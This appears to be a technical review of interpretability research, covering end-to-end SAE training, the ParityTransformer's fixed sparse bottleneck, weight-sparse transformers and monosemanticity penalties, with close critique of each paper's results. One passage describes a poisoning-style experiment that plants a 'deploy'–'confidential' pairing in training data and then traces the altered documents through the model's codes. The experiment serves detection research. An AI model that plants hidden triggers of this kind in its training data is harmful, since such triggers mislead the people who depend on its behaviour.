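$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\, y) + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

End-to-end training does not reward an SAE for using a latent to represent something that no later layer uses, such as the spelling difference in the earlier example. The table compares three SAEs on the smallest GPT-2 model.

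| Training loss, besides the L1 penalty | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The second SAE achieved the same loss as the first with fewer than half as many active latents. However, its reconstructions led to quite different activations in later layers, so the model may have been reaching similar predictions by a different computation. Retraining it from another random seed also produced quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore trained the third SAE with an added penalty for changing the activations in later layers. It kept most of the gain in sparsity, followed the original computation much more closely, and learned similar latents from different seeds.

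Chen and colleagues checked for the same problem in their adapted models and didn't find it. Activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than they had been before adaptation.

In automated scoring, Braun and colleagues found no difference between the first and third kinds of SAE when their L0 was similar. When their effects on the loss were similar, the third kind scored higher at two of the three layers tested. But as with the SoLU ratings, the scoring used only each latent's strongest activations.

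End-to-end training is slow because every step has to run the language model and pass gradients back through it. Chen and colleagues recorded how many hours each method took to reach the same loss:

| Model | Loss reached (nats) | Ordinary SAE plus LoRA | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours |
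| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours |

On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a loss of 2.67, which the adapted model never did. The end-to-end runs may still have been improving when the team stopped them after more than a week. LoRA was therefore faster in this comparison, but it is unclear which method would perform better with longer training.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that their method is about 10 million times faster than joint training. They divide the 6 trillion tokens used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B by the 15 million they use, which gives 400,000, and then divide by 3%, the share of parameters they train. Dividing by 3% exaggerates the speedup, because each training step still runs the whole model and passes gradients through frozen layers. Lai and Heimersheim had also suggested applying their own method by fine-tuning an existing model, which would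 avoid most of the compute needed for pretraining.

### One error, several ways to correct it

If a model can adapt to an SAE's errors so quickly, briefly fine-tuning the SAE might correct them instead. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned them for 25 million tokens on an equal mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. This reduced the loss gap by 20–50% without changing the language model. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, except when only 20 latents could fire on each token.

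He then compared several methods on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE, which had 80 active latents. Fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than putting LoRA adapters in all of the language model's layers, and much better than putting them only in the layers after the SAE. He also left both the model and the SAE unchanged and added either a small linear map or a small two-layer network to the SAE's output. Each achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights achieved more than half of that improvement.

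After Karvonen had fine-tuned the SAE, adding the linear map or the small network reduced the loss only slightly more. He concludes that all of these methods remove the same easily correctable error left by ordinary SAE training.

The linear map receives only the SAE's output, so it can't restore information that the SAE has discarded or change which latents fire. More than half of the gain must therefore come from changing how the same information reaches later layers. Reconstruction error weights all mistakes of the same size equally, even though the model's predictions are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others.

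In the example with texts A and B, the best correction is to raise the log-odds of T by a fixed amount whenever the latent fires. The SAE's decoder could make this correction by changing the latent's direction, as could a map after the SAE or an adapter in the next layer. Once one of them has made it, the others have nothing left to correct, which also fits the finding that adapters in the next layer alone achieve most of the gain. None of these changes requires the latent to give up one of its meanings.

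SAEs can achieve a similar improvement while the language model stays the same, so the smaller loss gap in Chen and colleagues' experiments is not evidence that the model formed a better representation. None of these short fine-tuning methods closed the whole gap. Some of the remaining error probably reflects information that no active latent carries. Recovering it would take more latents, a different dictionary, or a model that represents the information differently, which joint training tries to produce.

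Karvonen's SAEBench results also show that the loss gap is a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Fine-tuning improved sparse probing for SAEs with an L1 penalty but made them worse at removing spurious correlations. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs trained end to end from the start reached about the same loss as the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several tests, including absorption and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen suggests that their latents might be more faithful to the model's computation and therefore less interpretable, though he also suspects that training on consecutive, closely related tokens may have hurt them.

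### Later uses of short fine-tuning

Since then, researchers have mostly adopted the version that keeps the language model fixed. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) applied short end-to-end fine-tuning to a few of their SAEs for Gemma 3. Quirke and colleagues found that this fine-tuning could also improve transcoders when inserted into the model.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tunes existing SAEs into a new architecture that reconstructs activations better. The improvement barely changed how well classifiers using all of the SAE's latents could identify concepts. Their average accuracy on eight classification tasks was 93.71% with the new SAE and 93.69% with the original. This test can't show whether individual latents are polysemantic, because a classifier with access to every latent can combine several of them to identify one concept.

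The loss gap can become negative. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they chose the layer whose activation mattered most to the prediction and replaced that activation with the SAE's reconstruction. With 64 active latents, this lowered the loss to 0.20 nats below the original model's, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the effect to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. They also concluded from a fine-tuning experiment with the KL divergence that the effect came from the choice of layers, not the SAE's architecture.

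Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Zeng and colleagues use the actual next token to choose the layer, so the choice can convey information about that token even though, as they point out, the activation itself depends only on earlier text. Choosing among nine layers can convey up to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 nats, per token, far more than the improvement they found. Even if the improvement is genuine, a model that predicts text better than the original no longer behaves like the original. Its KL divergence from the original's predictions would be above zero, although its loss gap is below zero.

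## ParityTransformer: a sparse bottleneck from the start of pretraining

Short fine-tuning helps a model work with an SAE, but much of the gain comes from simple corrections that leave the latents unchanged. A model trained with a sparse bottleneck from its first step has more opportunity to form different representations. Tamkin and colleagues tried this, but their codebook model predicted text much worse when they started from random weights than when they fine-tuned an existing model. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) tried again with an architecture they call the ParityTransformer, using models of about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

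The bottleneck sits at the input of every MLP block. Its dictionary has more than 30,000 codes, each with a direction in the activation space. On each token it selects a few codes (48 in most of the models), multiplies each code's direction by a value, and adds the results. It then rescales the sum to the length of the original activation and passes it to the MLP block. The values are graded, like those of SAE latents, but they can also be negative. The directions come from a formula and stay fixed throughout training.

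### The cost of a learned dictionary

In a model with 2,048 dimensions, a learned dictionary of 32,768 codes has about 67 million parameters for its directions and another 67 million for its encoder. Putting a bottleneck of this size in each of 24 layers adds 3.2 billion parameters to a 1.3-billion-parameter model. An ordinary bottleneck also compares every activation with every code, although it uses only a few codes for each activation.

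A mixture-of-experts design would skip most of these comparisons, but a GPU would still have to load weights from its main memory for each group of codes it uses. Loading a group is only efficient if many tokens in a batch use it, but a code for a rare feature might fire only once per batch.

Mack and colleagues avoid the fetching by recomputing each direction whenever they need it. The table shows training time per token relative to an ordinary transformer of the same size. Two-level dictionaries have about 33,000 codes, and three-level ones have about 131,000.

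| Model | Time per token, computed directions | Time per token, learned dictionary | Total parameters with learned dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 1.47× | 4.62× | 1.0 billion |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 2.06× | 16.4× | 3.4 billion |
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 1.22× | 3.15× | 4.5 billion |
| 1.3 billion parameters, three levels | 1.55× | Out of memory | 14.2 billion |

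The last learned dictionary ran out of memory because each GPU held a full copy of the model. The team didn't try splitting the model across several GPUs.

### Computing a direction from its index

Every code has a number, its index $i$, and its direction depends only on the binary digits of that index:

$$\tilde{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathcal{R}\big(M\,\mathrm{bits}(i)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $M$ is a fixed table of zeros and ones, with one row for each coordinate. A coordinate's sign depends on how many of the index's digits are 1 at the positions where that coordinate's row has a 1. If the count is even, the coordinate is $+1/\sqrt{d}$, and if it is odd, the coordinate is $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The architecture is named after parity, which is whether a number is even or odd.

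With eight dimensions, an index has six binary digits, so there are 64 possible directions. The first half of each row of $M$ is the coordinate's number in binary. The second half is its reciprocal in an arithmetic with eight elements, where each number stands for a polynomial, 1 + 1 equals 0, and $z^3$ equals $z+1$. For example, 2 (binary 010) stands for $z$ and 5 (101) for $z^2+1$. Their product is $z^3+z$, which equals 1, so they are reciprocals. The table shows the calculation of the direction for index 25 (binary 011001).

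| Coordinate | Row of $M$ | Ones shared with 011 001 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 000 | 0 | + |
| 1 | 001 001 | 2 | + |
| 2 | 010 101 | 2 | + |
| 3 | 011 110 | 2 | + |
| 4 | 100 111 | 1 | − |
| 5 | 101 010 | 1 | − |
| 6 | 110 011 | 2 | + |
| 7 | 111 100 | 2 | + |

Direction 25 is therefore (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1)/√8. The same steps for index 16 (010000) give (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)/√8. These two directions agree on two coordinates and disagree on six, so their dot product is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5.

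In a real model the overlaps are much smaller. Mack and colleagues prove that for any two different codes

$$|\langle \phi_i, \phi_j\rangle| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

The bound is 0.83 for eight dimensions, 0.063 for 1,024 and 0.045 for 2,048. In the largest models, any two directions are therefore at least 87 degrees apart.

The proof uses the fact that multiplying two of these sign patterns coordinate by coordinate gives the pattern of a third index, which has a 1 wherever the first two indices differ. For example, indices 25 and 16 differ in the digits 001001, which is index 9, and its pattern has two plus signs and six minus signs. Two directions therefore have a small overlap if the third pattern has nearly equal numbers of plus and minus signs. Using reciprocals in $M$ ensures this for every pair, because a theorem from number theory then limits the imbalance to $2\sqrt{d}$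 on all coordinates except the first. The first coordinate always has a plus sign, which adds the $1/d$ to the bound on the overlap. The team credits Claude Opus 4.6 with suggesting this construction in place of a random $M$.

For 2,048 dimensions, $M$ has 2,048 rows of 22 digits, which take up about 6 kilobytes and could generate over 4 million directions. The team replaces the first $d$ directions with the coordinates. Each coordinate overlaps every computed direction by exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is within the bound.

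The bound applies to pairs of directions, but the bottleneck adds 48 at a time. If all 48 have equal strength and their overlaps are typically about $1/\sqrt{2048}$ with random signs, the other 47 distort a reading of any one of them by roughly 0.022 × √47, or 15% of its strength. That is usually small enough to tell active codes from inactive ones.

But directions that barely overlap can still be polysemantic, because the model learns when to use each code and could use the same one for several things. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any nearly perpendicular dictionary will produce interpretable features if a model's activations have to pass through it. They compare computed and learned dictionaries for speed but not for interpretability, so it is unclear whether fixed directions make the codes harder or easier to understand.

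### Searching from the top down

Directions take little compute to calculate, but the bottleneck still has to find the right ones, so it searches its dictionary level by level. The first level consists of the coordinates, and scoring one only requires reading its value. The bottleneck keeps the 16 coordinates with the largest absolute values, then scores only their fixed sets of children at the next level.

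In the small three-level model, every code above the bottom level has 256 children. The 16 coordinates therefore give 4,096 candidates at the second level, of which the bottleneck keeps 32. Those 32 give 8,192 candidates at the third level, of which it keeps 64. In total, the bottleneck scores about 12,000 directions instead of 131,000 and ends up with 112 active codes. The two-level models stop at the second level, with 48 active codes.

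The property behind the overlap bound also makes this search fast. A child's index differs from its parent's in a fixed set of digits, so the child's sign pattern is the parent's pattern multiplied by a fixed pattern. In the eight-dimensional example, code 16 could be a child of code 25 through pattern 9. To score code 16, the bottleneck multiplies the activation by the signs of code 25 and takes the dot product with pattern 9. All parents at a level use the same fixed patterns, so a GPU can score all the children with one ordinary matrix multiplication.

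The fixed patterns are random, so a child isn't necessarily a more specific version of its parent. In the three-level model, each second-level code has about eight possible parents among the 1,024 coordinates, and it can fire only if the bottleneck has selected at least one of them. At most about an eighth of the second-level codes are available on any token. The model may therefore have to activate a coordinate just to make one of its children available, regardless of what the coordinate represents, which would make first-level codes respond to unrelated things. The paper's scores don't separate the levels, so they can't show whether this happens.

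### Standardised scores and added losses

In early experiments, up to 90% of the codes stopped being used during training. Mixture-of-experts models prevent this by encouraging all experts to fire about equally often, but that would suit language poorly, because most of its features are rare. Mack and colleagues instead standardise each code's score, subtracting its running average and dividing by its standard deviation.

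For example, suppose one code's score averages about 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and another's averages about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a token where they score 5.5 and 1.8, the first code has the higher raw score, but the standardised scores are 0.5 and 4, so the bottleneck selects the second over the first. Standardising the scores eliminated unused codes in the early experiments. The bottleneck can also select a code because its score is unusually low, since it selects by absolute value.

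The team trained one large model with two further losses. The first rewards codes whose values vary a lot from token to token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{var}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{F}} \mathrm{Var}\big(a_i \text{ on tokens where code } i \text{ is active}\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of code $i$, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the codes that fire on some minimum number of tokens in the batch. This is meant to keep polysemantic codes with nearly constant values from dominating the others, so the team evidently expected some codes to be polysemantic.

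The second is the squared error between the bottleneck's input and output. Unlike a codebook, this dictionary isn't learned, so the error can fall only if the model's weights change to produce activations that fit its fixed directions. This is similar to joint training, except that the dictionary can't adapt to the model.

The team kept these losses because, in preliminary tests, the first improved sparse probing and the second improved automated interpretability. They then used the model with both losses for most of the interpretability comparisons, including those on the same two measures. This gives the ParityTransformer some advantage over baselines that had no similar adjustment.

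### What equal loss costs

Mack and colleagues trained every ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. For comparison, they trained ordinary dense transformers of the same size to about the same loss. HellaSwag and LAMBADA test how well a model completes short passages.

| Model | Training tokens | Validation loss | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 2.808 | 38.5% | 31.1% |
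| Large ParityTransformer, added losses | 20 billion | 2.842 | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| Large dense model | 3.0 billion | 2.828 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Small ParityTransformer, three levels | 20 billion | 3.133 | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Small ParityTransformer, two levels | 20 billion | 3.158 | 35.0% | 21.9% |
| Small dense model | 2.13 billion | 3.135 | 34.6% | 22.9% |

The paper concludes that ParityTransformers match or beat the dense models on every measure. This is true of the large model without the added losses and the small model with three levels, but the large model used for most interpretability tests has a higher loss than its dense counterpart and does worse on LAMBADA. The paper also concludes that the bottleneck imposes no obvious ceiling on capability. This goes too far, because the dense models stopped training after a fraction of the data and would have kept improving with more.

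The large ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as many tokens as the dense model and took 1.22 times as long on each. The two-level small model needed 9.4 times as many and took 1.47 times as long. Multiplying these gives the overall cost:

$$6.7 \times 1.22 \approx 8, \qquad 9.4 \times 1.47 \approx 14$$

The paper gives a range of 8 to 14 times for models with 1.3 billion parameters, but the upper figure comes from the small model. With three levels, the small model takes 2.06 times as long per token, which raises its compute time to about 19 times that of the dense model.

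The figure for the small model may still be too low. Training usually ends with a period of falling learning rate, when the loss often drops quickly. The team planned to train the small dense model on 10 billion tokens but stopped at 2.13 billion, before the learning rate had begun to fall. The large dense model needed 6.82 billion tokens when they stopped it early in the same way, but only 3 billion when they planned a full schedule. A full schedule would probably have let the small dense model reach the same loss sooner too.

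The team estimates that training one large ParityTransformer still costs only about $640. Most of the overhead comes from the extra training text, so the finished model shouldn't cost much more to run.

### What the bottleneck leaves dense

The MLP blocks receive only the bottleneck's output, so they can't use information missing from the active codes. Mack and colleagues present this as the main advantage over a post-hoc SAE, whose latents may describe patterns in the data that the model never uses.

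The guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of the model. Attention layers read the ordinary residual stream, and both they and the MLP blocks write dense vectors to it. Information can therefore pass between layers, and on to the final prediction, without appearing in any code. The neurons inside the MLP blocks can also still be polysemantic. The team tried putting bottlenecks before the attention layers too, but the features looked less interpretable at a similar loss, so they limited the design to MLP blocks.

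Cross-entropy is the main loss that determines how the model uses its codes, so Anthropic's objection applies if there are fewer codes than features. Each bottleneck in a two-level model has about 33,000 codes. The paper mentions work that found as many as 34 million interpretable features in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A model with 1.3 billion parameters surely represents fewer features, but it could easily represent too many for each to have its own code.

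### Two concepts on one code

Each code can be positive or negative. Mack and colleagues found that the two signs of a code usually correspond to unrelated concepts. For interpretation, they count each code as two features, one for each sign.

If the unit is a dictionary entry, this means most codes are polysemantic. Splitting them is still reasonable, because the MLP block can use the sign to distinguish the two concepts. But the concepts interfere when they occur together, as with the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. If one would give the code a value of 3 and the other −2, its value is 1.

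The team says that each half then corresponds to a single concept, but doesn't report how many halves respond to several unrelated things. The closest evidence is the automated interpretability score.

### Benchmark scores

The team ran SAEBench on layer 12 of the large model with the added losses, and on a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, both fitted to the large dense model. A Matryoshka SAE learns to reconstruct activations from small parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole. It is a strong baseline, since Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and on several tests of how well latents separate concepts.

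| Test | Parity bottleneck | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

The bottleneck did slightly better at sparse probing but clearly worse on automated interpretability. Predictions based on descriptions of its codes were wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 14% for the TopK SAE and 11% for the Matryoshka SAE. The paper's abstract doesn't mention this result. The score is an imperfect measure of interpretability, and the paper cites a finding that SAEs fitted to untrained transformers do almost as well on it. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that training with this bottleneck gives more monosemantic units than fitting an SAE afterwards.

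The bottleneck showed almost no feature absorption, much less than either SAE. This may be partly because its directions are fixed, so a parity code for "short" can't tilt towards "starts with S" as the SAE latent did. However, the MLP block could learn to get the first letter directly from a code for "short", and a code for words beginning with S could then stop firing on "short". The test would miss this because it relies on overlap between directions, and there would be none.

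The bottleneck scored well below both SAEs on the remaining tests, where a higher score means that latents separate concepts better. SAEBench doesn't recommend these tests for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters because the results are too noisy, so these scores are weak evidence here.

In all of these comparisons, the SAEs were fitted to a dense model trained on 3 billion tokens, only about two per parameter, while the ParityTransformer was trained on 20 billion. Matching loss is a sensible way to compare models of equal ability, but a model with so little training may not have formed clear representations of many rarer features. The ParityTransformer's better results could therefore come partly from longer training, though this does not as easily explain its lower automated interpretability score. SAEs fitted to a dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens would help show how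 much the longer training matters.

### Editing circuits

The most direct test of causal control uses pairs of prompts with different answers. In one task, the model reads "The nurse said that", and the aim is to make it predict the pronoun it would give for a doctor. Mack and colleagues encode the activation at the last token of each prompt, then edit the first code one step at a time, each time making the single edit that brings it closest to the second. They put the result back in the model and check whether the model now prefers the other answer.

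The other two tasks are working out which of two people receives an object and choosing a plausible end date for a war. On all three tasks, the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than four kinds of post-hoc SAE. The difference was smallest on the task about people. That task depends mostly on attention, where the model has no bottleneck.

However, an edit means different things for the two methods. One edit to the ParityTransformer can replace an active code with a different one, while one edit to an SAE changes the value of a single latent, so replacing one latent with another takes two edits. This could account for a large part of the difference, because the team tested small numbers of edits (one, two and four).

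The choice of layer may also favour the ParityTransformer. For each task, the team looked for the layer with the most influence on the answer by replacing its output at every token. This was layer 1 for both the pronoun and the date task in the dense model, and layers 6 and 10 in the ParityTransformer. The edits change only the last token, while the nurse or the starting date comes earlier in the prompt. By layer 1, attention may have moved little of that information to the last token, so even a perfect edit there might not change the answer. Replacing the whole activation at that token would show how much an edit there could change the answer in each model.

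The date task is also small, with 17 to 23 usable pairs in each run. The edits show that codes causally affect the model's answers, as expected from a bottleneck. They don't show how many unrelated things a code responds to, since the team chose different codes for each prompt.

### Steering and finding documents

To test steering, the team picked 100 broad concepts, such as religion and space. They found the codes or latents that were more active in texts about each concept and increased them while the model continued 30 news openings. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how far it had shifted towards the concept and, separately, on how fluent it was.

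The ParityTransformer's highest average concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE. Both are very low, since the judge's instructions define 0.5 as very subtle hints of the concept. The ParityTransformer also stayed more fluent as steering became stronger. The team suggests that later bottlenecks discard the unnatural parts of a change because those parts don't match any active code well.

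They steered the ParityTransformer at every layer but the dense model only at layer 12, because each worked best that way in early tests. The comparison shows what each method can do in practice, but not whether one code controls a concept better than one latent. Like the codebook experiments, it also doesn't rule out polysemantic units.

A final experiment used the small two-level ParityTransformer. Mack and colleagues inserted the word "deploy" followed by "confidential" in 1,024 places in the training text and fine-tuned the model on it. Given a new text containing "deploy", they then tried to find the altered documents responsible, by comparing the codes active in the text with those active in each document. The collection had 100 altered documents and 12,800 normal ones, so about 0.8% were altered. (The paper gives 0.078%, which is ten times too low.)

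The codes worked about as well as SAE latents overall and especially well in some later layers, though precision was low for every method. In this comparison, unlike the others, the SAEs came from the same model as the codes, so differences in training can't explain the result. This suggests that a ParityTransformer doesn't need post-hoc SAEs for some purposes, which saves the work of training one for each layer. The codes also did better in the model trained on 20 billion tokens than in one trained on 10 billion, which is another reason to be cautious about comparisons with a briefly trained dense model.

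### Sparse weights instead of sparse codes

A network can also become easier to interpret if each neuron has fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with dense models and removed more weights as training went on, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron that can read from only a few channels of the residual stream can't easily use a concept spread over many of them.

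| | ParityTransformer | Weight-sparse transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What is sparse | The codes at the input of each MLP block | The weights; activations only mildly, with about 1 in 4 nonzero |
| Units to interpret | Codes in a fixed dictionary | The model's own neurons and channels |
| Cost relative to a dense model | About 8 to 19 times, for training | 100 to 1,000 times, for training and use |

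The difference is large, though the figures for training overhead are only roughly comparable. Mack and colleagues multiplied tokens by measured training time, while Gao and colleagues estimated the computation needed to reach similar capability. Sparse weights are inefficient on current hardware, and Gao and colleagues don't expect models that use them ever to reach the capabilities of the best dense models.

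To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed it well when every other unit was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

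Their main measure of circuit size is the number of connections, meaning nonzero weights between the circuit's units. By this measure, a sparse model can have smaller circuits even with the same number of units. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 connections in a dense model but might have only 20 in a sparse one. So the circuits need not contain 16 times fewer units, and the units in a small circuit can still be polysemantic.

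The team therefore also examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

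In another circuit, the model computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The team realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the full model did close nested lists incorrectly when they were long. This correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence that the team understood the circuit than a plausible description of a unit would be.

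These results provide more evidence about the model's own neurons than the ParityTransformer paper does. Some units in the string circuit, but not all, were monosemantic across all the training data. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues judge this to be much less common than in dense models, but they don't give a count. They suggest that models may benefit from a little superposition, or that wider models might remove it. They chose the three circuits because they looked simple, so other units are probably harder to understand.

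Sparse weights and sparse activations seem to work well together. As the team removed more weights, activity in the residual stream became concentrated in fewer channels, even though the team didn't directly constrain it. Sparse weights also let the team keep more activations nonzero without the features becoming polysemantic. Some activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

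Because these models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" placed before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back. It is effectively an SAE whose latents are the activations of another working model.

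One part of the loss penalises errors in translating between the two models, in both directions. Another penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those from runs that begin in one model and finish in the other. The sparse model therefore has to learn a computation that can replace the dense one at each layer, which is a stricter requirement than reconstructing activations.

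The team tested this with four-layer models. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The team picked both signals by hand and describes the results as preliminary. Like a post-hoc SAE, the bridges leave the dense model's own neurons unchanged.

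## Penalising correlated or mixed units during fine-tuning

SAEs and sparse bottlenecks create new units to interpret. Another approach keeps a model's existing units and adds a training loss term that penalises units that overlap or mix concepts. This requires little extra computation but adds no units, so if a layer has more features than neurons, the features still have to share neurons. It also assumes that making neurons more monosemantic won't make the model worse, which two groups of researchers disputed in 2023 and 2024.

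### A dispute over monosemantic neurons

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed that large models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. Some of their evidence came from the Pythia language models, where switching off a neuron for French raised the loss on French text less in a model with 6.9 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. However, the larger model might just have several monosemantic neurons for French.

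To detect monosemantic neurons during training, they compared a neuron's current value $z$ with its past values:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the neuron's average and $S^2$ its variance. With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 7 scores 9. A high score means the neuron is far from its usual value, which is typical of neurons that rarely fire. The score doesn't depend on what the neuron fires for, so a neuron that fires strongly but rarely for both French and chess notation would also score highly.

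When a neuron scored highly, Wang and colleagues replaced its value with its average, so that later layers had to rely on other neurons. This can backfire in earlier layers. Suppose the neuron's true value is 7 but later layers receive its average, 1. The loss would usually fall if they received more, so an ordinary gradient step might raise the true value from 7 to 8. The team therefore reversed the sign of this gradient, which lowers the value towards 6. They tested both versions on a language model (BERT), image classifiers (Swin) and a rainfall forecaster, changing only the highest-scoring neuron in each batch.

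| Measure | Original | Ordinary gradient | Reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average language score, BERT | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet accuracy, smallest Swin | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet accuracy, largest Swin | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Rainfall error (lower is better) | 1003.41 | 1003.40 | 1003.25 |
| Change in $\phi$ after one update, largest Swin | −0.003% | +0.044% | −0.013% |

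The improvements are small, though tuning the settings raised the language score to 80.5 and lowered the rainfall error to 998.81. The ordinary gradient made neurons more monosemantic by the team's own measure, yet it produced a third of the improvement in the language score seen without tuning. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the model rely less on any single neuron, as dropout does by switching off neurons at random during training.

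Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, argued for the opposite conclusion. They first looked at a measure from earlier work, which multiplies the length of a neuron's input weights by its bias. In a toy model with $n$ features that never occur together, arranged evenly in two dimensions, the product is

$$\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n)-1}$$

This gives 0.33 for three features, 0 for four and −0.45 for five, so a lower value suggests that more features share the space. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion-parameter one, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But the 1-billion-parameter model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion-parameter one, and GPT-2 models showed no consistent trend with size.

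That weakens the evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim, but the measure is doubtful. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, the monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so they would probably have counted as polysemantic by this measure.

### The decorrelation penalty

Yan and colleagues then compared models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. DPO made the activations for different inputs less similar to one another. They took this as a sign of greater monosemanticity and added a penalty to strengthen it:

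$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.0001\,\lVert ZZ^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $Z$ is the activation vector for one input, scaled to length 1. The entries of $ZZ^\top$ are the cosine similarities between inputs, and the penalty is the sum of their squares, excluding each input's similarity to itself. For two inputs with a similarity of 0.6, the penalty is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 before the weighting.

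They applied the penalty to one layer in each of three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were continuing toxic text harmlessly without refusing, suggesting positive thoughts about a bad situation, and giving answers that don't just match the user's views. GPT-3.5 judged whether each output met the criteria. For comparison, they tried an L1 penalty on the activations.

| Model | Task | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation |
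|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| | Positive thoughts | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| | Positive thoughts | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| | Positive thoughts | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

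Decorrelation improved on plain DPO in all nine cases, but some of the tests seem very small. The sycophancy scores for the first and third models are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 test questions, so the improvement from 13.3 to 17.8 would be a difference of two questions. The results also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between tasks.

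Yan and colleagues concluded that monosemanticity helps a model and that training should encourage it. But they found that the decorrelation penalty also slowed overfitting to the small preference datasets, which could explain the better scores without any change in monosemanticity. The L1 penalty is a better test of their claim because it favours features that line up with single neurons. It averaged 46.8 over the nine cases, barely above the 46.2 for plain DPO, while decorrelation averaged 53.7.

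Their evidence about what individual neurons represent is limited. They list the words most closely linked to the most prominent dimensions of several layers after training. For the last layer, these included "killed" and "injured" for the toxicity data and "grateful" and "angry" for the positive-thoughts data, while those for earlier layers were mostly word fragments. They give no such list for a model trained without the penalty.

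### Why uncorrelated neurons can be polysemantic

Suppose that features A and B are independent and that each is present half the time. One neuron computes A + B and another computes A − B:

| Input | Neuron 1: A + B | Neuron 2: A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

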